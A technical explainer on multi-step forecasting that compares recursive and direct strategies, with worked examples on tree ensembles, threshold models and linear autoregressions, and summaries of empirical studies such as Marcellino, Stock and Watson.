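A direct model never receives a prediction as input, so it avoids carried-forward errors, mismatch between training and forecasting inputs, and plug-in error. Its training targets already include the effects of noise between the forecast date and the target day. In the sales example, a direct model for step 2 would train on many days like this one. Some were followed by sales of 4 and then about 5.2, and others by 8 and then about 2.8, so its forecast would approach 4.0. In *Forecasting from non‐linear models in practice*, Lin and Granger (1994) used a simulation to compare several ways of making two-step forecasts from nonlinear models, and suggested that fitting a new model for each horizon may be satisfactory.

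The direct strategy cannot remove the noise. With φ = 0.9, even a perfect direct model for step 10 has an error variance of 4.62. A fitted direct model also has estimation error, which can be large because its targets are noisier than one-step targets and it has fewer training rows. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, report that forecasters often prefer the direct strategy for nonlinear models because it avoids accumulated errors, but that results in practice are mixed.

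An error curve that rises with the horizon is therefore not evidence against recursion. In the example with φ = 0.9, the squared error of the best possible forecast more than quadruples between steps 1 and 10. To find out whether recursion adds to the error, the forecaster has to compare the recursive forecast with a direct model's forecast at the same step and on the same dates.

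## What changes when the iterated model is a tree?

The formulas for carried-forward error and plug-in error use the slope and curvature of the fitted function. A tree's forecast is constant within each leaf and jumps at the borders between leaves, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the jumps.

The toy shop's one-step tree forecast 6 for day 10 and then 7.67 for day 11. Its first test is whether lag 1 is below 6.5, so if the forecast for day 10 had been 6.4, the forecast for day 11 would still be 7.67, but if it had been 6.6, the forecast for day 11 would be 3. An error of 0.4 in the lag does not change the next forecast, while an error of 0.6 changes it by 4.67. A linear model would pass on the same share of either error.

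### Rare jumps, and what averaging does to them

Suppose a tree's forecast drops by 3 when lag 1 passes a threshold, and lag 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 10 units around it. An error of 0.1 in lag 1 moves it across the threshold in 1% of cases, and the forecast then changes by 3. A straight line that falls by 3 over the same range has a slope of −0.3, so the error changes its forecast by 0.03 every time. The average change is 0.03 for both, but the average squared change is 0.09 for the tree and 0.0009 for the line.

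Averaging many trees removes most of this difference, provided that their thresholds differ. With 10 trees and evenly spaced thresholds, each jump in the average is 0.3, and the average squared change falls to 0.009. With 100 trees, each jump is 0.03, an error of 0.1 crosses exactly one of them, and the result matches the line. The average is still a step function, because an ensemble of trees is equivalent to one very large tree. The single tree equivalent to M one-split trees can need up to 2^M leaves (Elder Research, *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, 2020). But the steps are so fine that the average behaves much like a smooth curve. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, proved that bagging smooths hard decisions such as a tree's splits, and that this lowers both variance and squared error.

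The same problem arises in threshold autoregressive models, which switch from one linear equation to another when a lag crosses a threshold. Petropoulos and colleagues report that critics objected to the jump, and that Chan and Tong responded in 1986 with a model that forecasts from a weighted average of the two equations. A forest does something similar by averaging trees that place the threshold at different values. If the series does change abruptly at one value and the training sample is large, the trees will split close to that value, and the average will keep the jump.

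### A worked example with one threshold

Suppose sales average 6 after a day with sales of at most 5, and 3 after a day with higher sales. Each day's sales are this average plus normal noise with standard deviation 2. A tree with one split can represent this rule exactly, so assume the model has no estimation error. Today's sales are 4.

The recursive forecast for tomorrow is 6. Because 6 is above 5, the next forecast is 3, and the forecasts keep alternating between 6 and 3.

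The conditional means are different. Tomorrow's sales are normally distributed around 6, so they are at most 5 with probability 30.9%. The mean for the day after is 0.309 × 6 + 0.691 × 3 = 3.93. For later days, it is enough to track p(h), the probability that sales at step h are at most 5. After a day of at most 5, the next day is also at most 5 with probability 0.309. After a busier day, sales are normal around 3, and that probability is 0.841. So

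p(h+1) = 0.309·p(h) + 0.841·(1 − p(h))

and the conditional mean at step h + 1 is 3 + 3·p(h).

| Steps ahead | Conditional mean | Recursive forecast | Noise variance | Squared error added by recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 3 | 5.92 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 5.03 | 6 | 5.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 3 | 6.25 | 2.08 |
| Far ahead | 4.65 | 6 or 3 | 6.23 | 1.83 or 2.71 |

By step 4 the recursive forecast has a third more squared error than the best possible forecast, although the model is exactly right. All of the excess is plug-in error, and the formula for smooth functions does not account for it because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. At step 2, for example, the formula gives a correction of zero when the correct value is 0.93.

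For a single threshold, the plug-in error is the size of the jump times the probability that noise carries the actual value to the other side of the threshold. At step 2 the error is 3 × 0.309 = 0.93. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability would be 2.3% and the error 0.07. If it had a standard deviation of 4, the error would be 1.20. The error stays below 1.5, half the jump, however large the noise is. With a smooth function, by contrast, doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples the error.

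A direct tree for two steps ahead avoids this problem. After days with sales of at most 5, sales two days later average 3.93. After busier days, they average 3 + 3 × 0.841 = 5.52. With enough data, the direct tree learns both averages with one split at 5. The one-step tree's leaves are in the opposite order, with the higher value after quieter days.

Averaging can also stop the alternation. Suppose a forest's trees place their thresholds evenly between 3 and 7, so that the average forecast falls almost in a straight line from 6 to 3, with a slope of −0.75. From sales of 4, recursion gives 5.25, 4.31, 5.02 and 4.49, and settles near 4.71. From step 2 on, these forecasts are much closer to the conditional means than those of the exact rule, but at step 1 the forest forecasts 5.25 when the correct value is 6. If the thresholds lay between 4.5 and 5.5, the slope would be −3 and the path would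 again be 6, 3, 6, 3. The alternation dies out only if the slope is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which here means spreading the thresholds over more than 3 units.

The calculation is easy only because the leaves are constants, so the next day's distribution depends just on which side of the threshold today's value falls. In threshold models with a linear equation on each side, it also depends on the exact value. For these models, *On forecasting SETAR processes* describes exact formulas more than two steps ahead as very difficult or even impossible to obtain.

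Clements and Smith (1997), in *The Performance of Alternative Forecasting Methods for SETAR Models*, measured the error by simulation. They generated series from models with two linear regimes, estimated each model from 200 observations and forecast the next ten values. They compared recursion without noise with a benchmark that averaged many simulated futures. The results depended on how much the regimes differed. The table gives the extra squared error relative to the benchmark at step 5, with normal noise.

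| Slope below and above the threshold | Recursion | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and −0.8 | 21% | 2% |
| −0.8 and 0.6 | 19% | 5% |
| −0.6 and −0.4 | 4% | 5% |

Bias caused most of the recursive forecasts' extra error. When the two regimes were similar, the direct models had no advantage. Recursion also did well on real data for US gross national product in 1991–1994, with 8% to 14% less squared error than the benchmark at two to five quarters ahead. That comparison has only 12 forecast dates, and Clements and Smith doubted that the threshold model described the economy reliably. Still, a theoretical plug-in error evidently doesn't have to show up in a small test.

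### Why the forecasts of a forest cannot explode

A linear model with an estimated coefficient of 1.01 produces recursive forecasts that grow without limit, but a forest cannot. A single tree never predicts a value outside the range of its training targets, so an average of trees cannot either, whatever lagged values it receives. Martínez and Frías state the same limit for autoregressive trees.

The limit is weaker for boosting, because a boosted model adds trees instead of averaging them. Suppose sales were 0 after two quiet days and 10 when only one of the last two days was busy, and the training data contain no case of two busy days in a row. Boosted one-split trees learn the effect of each day separately and add the two effects, so after enough rounds the model predicts nearly 20 after two busy days, about twice the largest training target. A boosted model's recursive path still cannot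 grow without limit, because no forecast can exceed the starting value plus the sum of every tree's largest leaf value.

Such overshooting seems to be uncommon when the inputs are simply very large. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) fitted 48 boosted models to artificial data and gave them inputs above the training range. The highest forecast was 95% of the largest training target.

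These limits keep the forecasts from growing without bound, but the errors can still be large. If past sales ranged from 0 to 100, a recursive forest can be wrong by 100 at every step.

### Why the path ends in a constant or a cycle

A recursion that uses only lags also eventually produces forecasts that repeat in a cycle. A tree with L leaves can produce at most L different forecasts. After p steps, all p lags are earlier forecasts, so at most L^p combinations of inputs are possible. One of these combinations must eventually recur, and because the same combination always gives the same next forecast, the path repeats from then on. The cycle may be a single value.

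The toy shop's tree has three leaves and two lags, so once both lags are forecasts, they can form at most nine pairs of leaf values. From day 10 onward, its forecasts are 6, 7.67, 3, 6, 7.67, 3 and so on. The tree was trained on only seven rows, so this three-day pattern is less reliable than it looks.

Martínez and Frías give one example of a recursive forecast that cycles and one that stays constant. One of their artificial series is quarterly, with levels of about 10, 20, 5 and 15 in the four quarters. A four-leaf tree using lag 1 predicts 10 after 15, 20 after 10, 4.9 after 20 and 15 after 4.9. Its recursive forecast repeats the seasonal pattern correctly for two years. Another of their series rises steadily, but the tree forecasts 18 at all eight steps. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) lists limit cycles, which are repeating paths,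 among the behaviours that threshold models can describe.

A repeating forecast is therefore not evidence of seasonality in the data. In the threshold example, the recursive forecast alternates forever, while the conditional mean levels off at 4.65.

In practice, a forest of several hundred trees has so many distinct outputs that its path may take far longer than any useful horizon to complete a cycle, and the path resembles that of the smooth curve the forest approximates. Other inputs also weaken the result. If the model uses the weekday, the weekday becomes part of the combination, so the path ends in a cycle that lasts a whole number of weeks. If it uses a planned price that never follows a repeating schedule, a cycle is no longer guaranteed.

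### Trends

Because a tree predicts averages of past targets, its iterated forecasts cannot explode, but they also cannot extend a trend beyond the range of those targets. An example of such a trend is the rise in total M5 sales over 1,941 days, plotted in *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023). The direct strategy has the same limit, because each of its trees also averages past targets.

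The usual remedy is to change what the tree predicts. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, …, 10 with three lags gives seven training rows. That is too few for the R package by Martínez and Frías to make any split with its default settings, so the tree predicts the same average for every input. The table shows how the recursive forecasts for the next three values depend on the target. Its last column gives the scores that Martínez and Frías measured with a single tree and five lags on 23,000 real yearly series, six years ahead, where lower is again better.

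| What the tree predicts | Next three forecasts | Mean score, yearly series |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 7, 7, 7 | 7.90 |
| The change from the previous value | 11, 12, 13 | 4.02 |
| The value minus the mean of its lags | 11, 12, 13 | 3.39 |
| The value divided by the mean of its lags | 13.4, 16.1, 19.6 | 4.56 |

In the last two rows, the yearly test also subtracted the mean from the lags or divided the lags by the mean. The tree that predicted the value itself did badly because about 76% of the yearly series left their historical range during the test period. Dividing by the mean suits exponential growth but overshoots on a straight line, as in the small example.

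Dividing by a level also helps global models. If every series is expressed as a multiple of its own average, the tree can forecast a doubling for one product because other products have doubled before. The ceiling on that forecast is then the largest multiple in the pool instead of the largest in the product's own history.

### What differencing costs

Adding up predicted changes also adds up their errors, as in the earlier example of a 336-step forecast, so a constant bias of b in each change becomes h·b by step h. With b = 0.1, the accumulated error is 2.8 units by day 28. If the errors had the same typical size but were unrelated from one day to the next, they would partly cancel, and their sum would typically be about 0.5.

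A tree trained on changes can easily produce a constant bias. If it finds no useful split, it predicts the average training change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes. The whole forecast then depends on just those two observations. For example, if a series with no trend happens to end 10 units above its start after 100 changes, the tree predicts a rise of 0.1 at every step. More generally, the predicted changes eventually become constant or cycle, so the forecast levels eventually follow a straight line, possibly with a repeating pattern on top.

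Other transformations accumulate bias more slowly than differencing. If the tree predicts the value minus the mean of its p lags, the error at each step is b plus the average of the previous p errors. With five lags, the error reaches about 2.5·b at step 6, compared with 6·b for differencing. This may partly explain why subtracting the mean scored better on the yearly series, although Martínez and Frías differenced only the series that a statistical test selected.

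Seasonal differencing, which predicts the change from the same point in the previous season, adds the bias b once per season. With daily data and a weekly difference, the error at day 28 is 4·b. A direct model can avoid the sum by predicting the change from the latest observed value to the target day.

### Detrending and linear leaves

A forecaster can also use a separate model for the trend. *Telescope* (2023), an automatic forecasting system, removes the trend from the series and trains XGBoost on the remainder. The final forecast then depends on how well the other model extends the trend. März and Rasul (2024) add in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* that the method works less well on series without a clear trend or seasonal pattern, that it is hard to maintain for thousands of series, and that the separate trend models cannot learn from one another.

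Trees with linear leaves have a small linear equation in each leaf instead of a constant, so their forecasts can continue beyond the training range. Shi, Li and Li (2018), in *Gradient Boosting with Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees*, made this practical for boosting by restricting each equation to a limited number of the variables tested on the path to its leaf. LightGBM offers such trees as an option. *SETAR-Tree* (2022) is a similar design built for forecasting, and its leaves contain regressions trained on many series. In März and Rasul's approach, the trees output the coefficients of a classical model, such as the weights on its lags, and that model makes the forecast.

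All three designs lose the protection against explosive forecasts. If a recursive forecast reaches a leaf whose equation multiplies lag 1 by 1.05, and stays there, it grows by 5% a step and almost quadruples in 28 steps. Shi and colleagues penalize steep leaf equations, which makes such growth less likely but does not rule it out.

### Forecasting a total with a model trained on its parts

The ceiling causes the largest errors when the target is far larger than anything in the training data. Islam and Mohammed of Field Nation, an online marketplace where companies hire technicians, trained a global boosted model on the monthly spending of 5,658 business customers, using lags in their original units. They then gave the model the lags of the marketplace's total and had it forecast that total for January to May 2026. The forecasts were too low by a factor of 30 to 50.

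The ceiling on a tree's forecasts sets a minimum error. If no forecast exceeds the largest training target, and the total is g times that target, the error is at least 1 − 1/g of the total. The marketplace total was about 8 times the largest customer's spending, so the error had to be at least 87.5%. It was 97.8%, because the top leaf averages the largest customers with smaller ones. In a monthly version of the M5 data, the total was 113 times the largest series, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 496. On artificial data, even a total only 1.15 times the largest series produced an error of 34%.

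Few forecasters would encounter this failure, because they usually forecast each product and add up the results, or fit a separate model to the total. Islam and Mohammed say this is why earlier studies had not reported it. Their comparison of remedies is useful more generally because it tests each one first one step ahead with observed lags and then recursively. The table gives the average percentage error of the total for both tests.

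| Remedy | Artificial data | Marketplace | M5 | Australian tourism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 → 93.5 | 97.8 → 98.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 96.1 → 96.1 |
| Divide each series by its average | 11.7 → 17.2 | 5.4 → 8.2 | 8.2 → 17.9 | 9.6 → 10.4 |
| Add the total to the training data with a large weight | 14.9 → 61.4 | 15.1 → 27.1 | 14.7 → 33.6 | 14.0 → 15.0 |
| Predict the change from a year earlier | 6.9 → 6.6 | 11.0 → 10.9 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 4.6 → 4.5 |

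Adding the total to the training data lets the tree predict values only up to the highest total so far. When the total keeps growing, each recursive step needs a value above the top leaf, and the forecast falls further behind. On M5, the error rose from 7% at the first step to 49% at the twelfth. Direct models removed most of that drift, cutting the error in single runs from 45% to 10% on M5 and from 37% to 16% on the marketplace data. But they also failed without one of the remedies for scale.

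Linear leaves helped only partly. Training LightGBM's version with absolute error left the forecast error at 99.9%. Training it with squared error gave forecast errors of 26% to 70% one step ahead, depending on the random seed, and 48% to 86% under recursion.

Predicting the change from a year earlier is the only remedy in the table whose error did not grow under recursion, and Islam and Mohammed recommend it for recursive use. They attribute its success to the yearly difference being scale-free, but a difference, unlike a ratio, depends on the size of the series. At 8% growth, a customer who spent 1,000 adds 80, while a marketplace that took in 8 million adds 640,000. A tree trained on customers cannot predict a change that large, so its forecast for the marketplace total is probably close to last year's value. That would explain why the error is the same with observed and predicted lags,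 and why it hardly varies between training runs. If so, the result is weak evidence about how trees trained on differenced data behave under recursion.

The test periods also favour this remedy. They ran for 5 months on the marketplace data and 12 months on M5 and tourism, so the value from a year earlier had always been observed. From month 13 onward, the program would have to add predicted changes to its earlier forecasts, and any bias would be added again each year.

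## What did linear models show about the choice?

With a one-lag linear model, the recursive forecast for step h multiplies today's value by the h-th power of one estimated coefficient. The direct forecast multiplies today's value by a coefficient estimated separately for that step. Simple formulas give the error of both forecasts in large samples, but no such formulas are known for forests. Economists, who call the recursive strategy "iterated", used linear models in the first large comparisons on real data.

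### When the model is right

If the forecaster knows the mean of the earlier process, y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) + ε(t) with noise variance 1, both strategies estimate the same number, 0.9^h. In large samples, neither is therefore biased, and they differ only in estimation variance.

The estimate of φ has variance (1 − φ²)/n, where n is the number of observations. Multiplying it by the amplification factor for one lag, (h·φ^(h−1))², gives the variance of the recursive coefficient:

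h²·φ^(2(h−1))·(1 − φ²)/n

The direct coefficient is the sample correlation between values h days apart. Bartlett's formula, a standard result on such correlations, gives its variance as

[(1 + φ²)(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²) − 2h·φ^(2h)]/n

At step 1 both expressions equal (1 − φ²)/n. At step 2 with φ = 0.9, the recursive variance is (4 × 0.81 × 0.19)/n = 0.616/n. The direct variance is (1.81 × 0.3439/0.19 − 4 × 0.6561)/n = 0.652/n, which is 6% larger.

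| Steps ahead | True coefficient | Recursive variance × n | Direct variance × n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.616 | 0.652 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 2.045 | 2.718 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 2.852 | 5.937 | 2.08 |

The direct regression is less precise than recursion because its ten-step target contains ten days of noise, and neighbouring rows share nine of those days. Unlike the direct regression, recursion also uses the fact that the ten-step coefficient must be the tenth power of the one-step coefficient.

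Ing (2003), in *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes*, made the same comparison differently, by deriving the squared error that estimation adds to each forecast. With one lag and noise variance σ², the recursive strategy adds h²·φ^(2(h−1))·σ²/n. The direct strategy adds σ²/n times the h-term sum 1 + 3φ² + 5φ⁴ + …. At step 10 these come to 15.0 and 31.2 times σ²/n, again a ratio of 2.08.

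Doubling the estimation variance raises the total squared error only slightly. With 100 observations, estimation adds 0.15 to the squared error of the recursive forecast at step 10 and 0.31 to that of the direct forecast. Noise adds 4.62 to both, so the direct forecast's squared error is only 3.4% larger. With 1,000 observations, the gap is about 0.35%.

### Lags that the model doesn't need

Ing proved that recursion has the smaller estimation error at every step beyond the first, in large samples, whenever the model has at least as many lags as the process. But unneeded lags can cost far more than the wrong strategy. Ing (2004), in *Selecting Optimal Multistep Predictors for Autoregressive Processes of Unknown Order*, gives two-step formulas for any number of lags. For the process above they yield these additions to the squared error, in units of σ²/n:

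| Lags in the model | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.24 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 12 | 22.34 | 23.34 |

A direct model with one lag easily beats a recursive model with twelve. An unneeded lag probably harms a tree's forecasts less than a linear model's, since least squares gives every lag a coefficient while a tree can leave a lag out of its splits.

The two strategies may also need different numbers of lags. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the value two days earlier, plus noise. A one-step forecast needs yesterday's value, but a two-step forecast needs only today's. The direct two-step model can therefore estimate one coefficient instead of the recursive model's two, which reduces the estimation error added to the forecast by about 39%.

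This advantage depends on coefficients that the forecaster doesn't know. In a process with coefficients 0.9 and −0.81 on two lags, the best three-step forecast is −0.729 times the latest value. In Ing's simulation of 20,000 such series of 150 observations, a direct model with one lag added 30% less estimation error than a recursive model with two. With coefficients 0.5 and −0.25, the three-step forecast again needs only one lag, but the direct model added 72% more estimation error than the recursive model.

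Ing's solution is to choose the candidate with the smallest total squared error on past forecasts. The candidates are direct models with different numbers of lags, and recursive models with at least as many lags as the best one-step forecaster. At each past date, the forecaster refits every candidate on the data available by then, forecasts h steps ahead and records the squared error. This procedure is called rolling-origin evaluation. Ing proved that the chosen candidate is eventually the best combination of strategy and lags, provided that the longest model considered has enough lags.

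### When a lag is missing

A model is misspecified if its form or inputs cannot represent the true process. Suppose that

y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + 0.3·y(t−2) + ε(t)

and the forecaster fits only one lag. The correlation between neighbouring days, r₁, satisfies r₁ = 0.5 + 0.3·r₁, so it is 0.714. Two days apart, the correlation is r₂ = 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.3 = 0.657.

The one-step regression finds 0.714, and recursion squares it to get 0.510. The direct regression finds 0.657, the best coefficient for a two-step forecast from one lag. Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, a survey of this literature, gives the extra squared error of the recursive forecast as

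(r₂ − r₁²)²/(1 − r₂²) = 0.0216/0.568 = 3.8%

More data cannot remove this error. The recursive coefficient is also less precise here, with a variance of 1.86/n by Bartlett's formula, against 1.13/n for the direct coefficient. The excess error rises to 5.6% at step 4, then falls to 2.1% at step 10 because both forecasts approach the mean.

Adding the missing lag reduces the error more than switching from recursive to direct forecasting. With noise variance 1, the squared error two steps ahead is 1.32 for the one-lag recursive model and 1.27 for the one-lag direct model. With two lags and plenty of data, it is 1.25 for both strategies.

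The problem also comes partly from how the forecaster fitted the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.811, which squares to about 0.657, a one-lag model would give the best two-step forecast by recursion but a slightly worse one-step forecast. McElroy concludes in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* that differences between the strategies come chiefly from the fitting method, and that their size depends on how the model is misspecified.

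The loss can be much larger than 3.8%. If each value is 0.8 times the value two days earlier plus noise, values on neighbouring days are uncorrelated, so a recursive model with one lag forecasts the mean at every step. Its squared error at step 2 is 2.8 times the direct model's.

The same thing can happen with trees. If daily sales have a weekly pattern and a forest is given only lags 1 to 3, its recursive forecast for day 7 uses only the predictions for days 4 to 6. The direct model for day 7 uses today's sales, which fall on the same weekday as the target. But both strategies use the same poor model for day 1, so adding lag 7 is a better fix than switching to the direct strategy.

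Missing lags also make recursive forecasts worse when a series combines a slowly moving level with daily noise. Suppose the two parts have equal variance and the level has a correlation of 0.98 from one day to the next. Values one day apart then have a correlation of 0.49, and values ten days apart 0.41. In a ten-day forecast from one lag, recursion keeps 0.49 to the tenth power of today's gap from the mean, which is almost nothing, while a direct model correctly keeps 41%. The recursive forecast has 20% more squared error. A one-step model needs many lags to average out the noise and find the level, though a tree model can use a single rolling mean instead.

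### 170 economic series

Before 2006, the largest study of whether real series resemble the first calculation or the second had covered nine series, with mixed results. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Their first forecasts for most series date from January 1979, and they refitted every model each month on all the data up to that month.

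They either fixed the number of lags at 4 or 12, or chose it with the Akaike criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian criterion (BIC), which both weigh fit against the number of coefficients. AIC tends to give more lags than BIC. The table gives the squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the recursive forecast, averaged over series, so a number below 1 favours the direct strategy.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
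|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135 series) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For most series, four lags were enough, and the direct strategy only added variance. Its disadvantage grew with the horizon, as in the first calculation.

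Prices, wages and money behaved like the slowly moving level with noise. Their monthly changes contain shocks that largely reverse a month later, so a good one-step model needs many lags. Compared with a recursive model with 4 lags, switching to the direct strategy cut the error at 12 months by 13%, using 12 lags cut it by 20%, and doing both cut it by 21%. The direct strategy therefore added almost nothing once the model had enough lags.

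Marcellino and colleagues also ranked all eight combinations of strategy and lag rule for each series. A recursive forecast was the best for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months. Recursion with lags chosen by AIC had the lowest or joint lowest average error at every horizon.

The results varied widely between series. At 24 months, under every lag rule, the direct error was at least about 20% larger than the recursive error for a tenth of the series and at least 7% smaller for another tenth. In a second experiment, the models forecast each series from its own lags and those of one other series, which doubled the number of coefficients. With 12 lags, the direct error at 24 months was then 16% larger on average than the recursive error, up from 10%.

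If estimation variance explains the result, the direct strategy should catch up as the training data grow, and it did slightly better in the second half of the test period. Even then, each model had at most about 500 monthly observations. A global tree model trained on millions of rows has much less estimation variance to reduce, so the result for short single series may not carry over to it. Recursion also has no plug-in error with linear models, an advantage it lacks with nonlinear models.

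Later work found broadly similar results. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* used the same 170 series and added theory and simulations, which favoured recursion in small samples and at long horizons. Direct forecasts could do better when the model left out part of the series' dynamics. *An empirical investigation of direct and iterated multistep conditional forecasts* compared the two methods on forecasts that assume a future path for another variable, such as a shop's planned prices. Recursion generally did better there too.

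### Where the direct strategy wins

Chevillon sees little hope for the direct strategy when a series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and the model is correct. The survey finds gains mainly in three situations:

- The series has no usual level to return to, and the forecaster estimates the coefficient instead of fixing it at 1.
- The level of the series shifts and the model does not allow for it.
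- The model ignores shocks that partly reverse at the next step.

The combination of the first and third matters most. In simulations that Chevillon reviews, Clements and Hendry found that the two strategies were about equally accurate when only one of these conditions was present, but the direct strategy was more accurate when both were. In that case, ignoring the reversals pushes the estimated coefficient below 1. Recursion multiplies this bias by h in the h-step coefficient, but it enters the direct coefficient only once.

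The gains can also grow with the horizon. Tiao and Tsay simulated a series with long memory, in which the correlation between values fades very slowly as they get further apart, and forecast it with a model whose memory was too short. Fitting the model separately for each horizon reduced the squared error by about 6% at step 4, 26% at step 20 and 57% at step 50. Most of the US series showed the opposite pattern.

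Chevillon also concludes that the direct strategy can be more accurate in large samples even if the model is correct, which seems to contradict Ing. But Chevillon's result depends on estimating the direct model by the generalised method of moments with a correction for correlated errors, while Ing's theorem is about ordinary least squares. Ordinary least squares is closer to how forecasters usually train trees, since both minimise squared error without such a correction.

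### A recent method called direct

A much larger gain appears in Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025), in *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data*. They report that their direct method reduced the average error by 33%. But they use the word "direct" for something else. Their method works as follows:

1. Train several models and forecast one year ahead with a weighted average of them.
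2. Add that forecast to the training data as if it were an observation, retrain, and forecast up to year five.
3. Add those forecasts too, retrain once more, and forecast the remaining 20 to 30 years.

The forecasts within each stage are recursive, and the later stages train on predictions. No model is trained to forecast several steps ahead from observed values alone, so the experiment compares recursive forecasting with and without retraining. The models, none of them tree-based, are a neural network, exponential smoothing with a trend, linear and quadratic trend lines, and a constant growth rate.

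The gains averaged 28% on annual data, 37% on quarterly data, 49% on monthly data and 20% on six stock indices. The added forecasts contain no new information about the series, so the improvement must come from how retraining changes the models. Retraining may pull the less stable models towards the group average.

The scoring also makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Łapiński and Ziółkowski's formula divides each error by the forecast instead of the actual value, so a forecast close to zero can produce a very large score. For annual long-term interest rates, the average error fell from 6.5 times the forecast to 3.2 times. Those models forecast the next 35 years from 19 years of data per country, and neither version would have been very useful.

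## Which strategy has more bias, and which more variance?

The results for linear models suggest that, as a general rule, the recursive strategy has high bias and low variance, and the direct strategy has low bias and high variance. Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024) describe this as the classical view in *Stratify*, a comparison of forecasting strategies. They judge bias by the error with unlimited training data, which can stay above the noise level for a recursive forecast but falls to it for a direct forecast if the model is flexible enough. For nonlinear models, the rule about bias mostly still holds, but the rule about variance often fails.

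### Two steps ahead

A two-step recursive forecast uses the one-step model twice, so it contains two one-step errors. Ben Taieb and Atiya worked out how they combine. The model multiplies the first error by its slope, the change in the forecast when lag 1 rises by one unit. The second error, which the model makes at the predicted input, enters the forecast in full.

Recursion can increase bias or reduce it. Suppose a one-step model forecasts 0.5 too high everywhere. If its slope is 0.9, the two-step forecast is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 too high. If its slope is −0.6, as in the earlier example in which quiet days follow busy ones, the two-step forecast is only 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 too high, because the first error partly cancels the second.

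Variance works similarly. Suppose the estimation variance is 1 at both inputs and the slope is 0.9. The first error contributes 0.9², or 0.81, so the total is 1.81 if the two errors are unrelated. If the same quirk of the training sample causes both, the errors add up and the variance is 1.9², or 3.61. Errors are often related in a linear model, because one set of coefficients determines the forecast everywhere. A method that averages similar past days uses different days for different inputs, so its two errors are nearly unrelated unless the inputs are close together.

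Estimation variance also affects bias when the function is curved. In the sales example, where the noise variance is 4, recursion leaves out the plug-in term, so its two-step forecast is 0.2 too low. But the first forecast varies from one training sample to another, and this variation raises the average two-step forecast, just as noise raises the average outcome. An estimation variance of 1 would offset 0.05 of the 0.2. Ben Taieb and Atiya write that a high variance tends to make the bias worse, but in this example the estimation variance would have to exceed 8, twice the noise variance, for that to happen.

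They conclude that recursion generally has the higher variance, especially when the fitted function is steep. Their formulas alone do not establish this, because they do not determine the direct model's variance. For example, a method might forecast by averaging what followed n similar past days, far enough apart that their noise is unrelated. If the noise has variance σ², the one-step forecast has variance σ²/n, and the recursive two-step forecast has variance (1 + slope²)·σ²/n. The direct two-step forecast averages the outcomes two days after each of the n similar days. If the function is nearly straight, the noise in each outcome has variance (1 + slope²)·σ², so the direct forecast has the same variance as the recursive one.

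Recursive forecasting does worse than direct forecasting when it repeats the same error at every step. Many steps ahead, its forecasts settle near the usual level of the series, so it averages almost the same n past days each time. If the slope there is 0.9 and the fitted curve is too high by e, each step adds e to 90% of the previous error, and the forecast ends up 10e too high. The variance of the recursive forecast therefore approaches 100·σ²/n, where σ² is the one-step noise variance. A direct model for a distant day averages n outcomes that each have noise variance 5.26·σ², so its variance is 5.26·σ²/n.

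### Simulations with nearest neighbours and neural networks

Ben Taieb and Atiya measured bias and variance on artificial series, for which they could calculate the conditional mean. They used three processes:

- one that moves smoothly between two linear rules
- a small neural network fitted to the yearly number of sunspots
- a linear model with six lags, also fitted to the sunspot numbers

For each process, they generated 2,000 training series of 50, 100 or 400 points. They trained every strategy on each series and forecast from the same 2,000 starting points. To find the conditional mean, they simulated 30,000 continuations from each starting point.

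The models were nearest neighbours and a neural network with at most five hidden units. Nearest neighbours finds the past days whose lags most resemble today's and forecasts a weighted average of what followed those days. Five-fold validation determined the number of lags and the other settings separately for each training series, so the measured variance includes any instability in these choices.

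The recursive strategy generally had the highest variance, which for most processes rose clearly with the horizon. Its bias was sometimes high and sometimes the lowest of all the strategies. Its performance relative to the other strategies was best on short series and worsened as the series grew longer, except on the linear process. The direct strategy improved relative to the others as the series grew, and at 400 points it generally had the lowest bias.

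These results contradict the rule that recursion has low variance, and they show that the choice of model matters. With neural networks, recursion did well on the sunspot network and the linear process. The fitted network could represent both processes exactly, so iterating it added little error. The direct strategy had high variance with neural networks, which Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute to training each step's model separately.

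They attribute the direct strategy's weakness on short series to its loss of training rows. With two lags and 50 points, the model for ten steps ahead has 39 rows, compared with 48 for the one-step model. This raises its variance by 23% if variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows. At 400 points the increase is about 2%.

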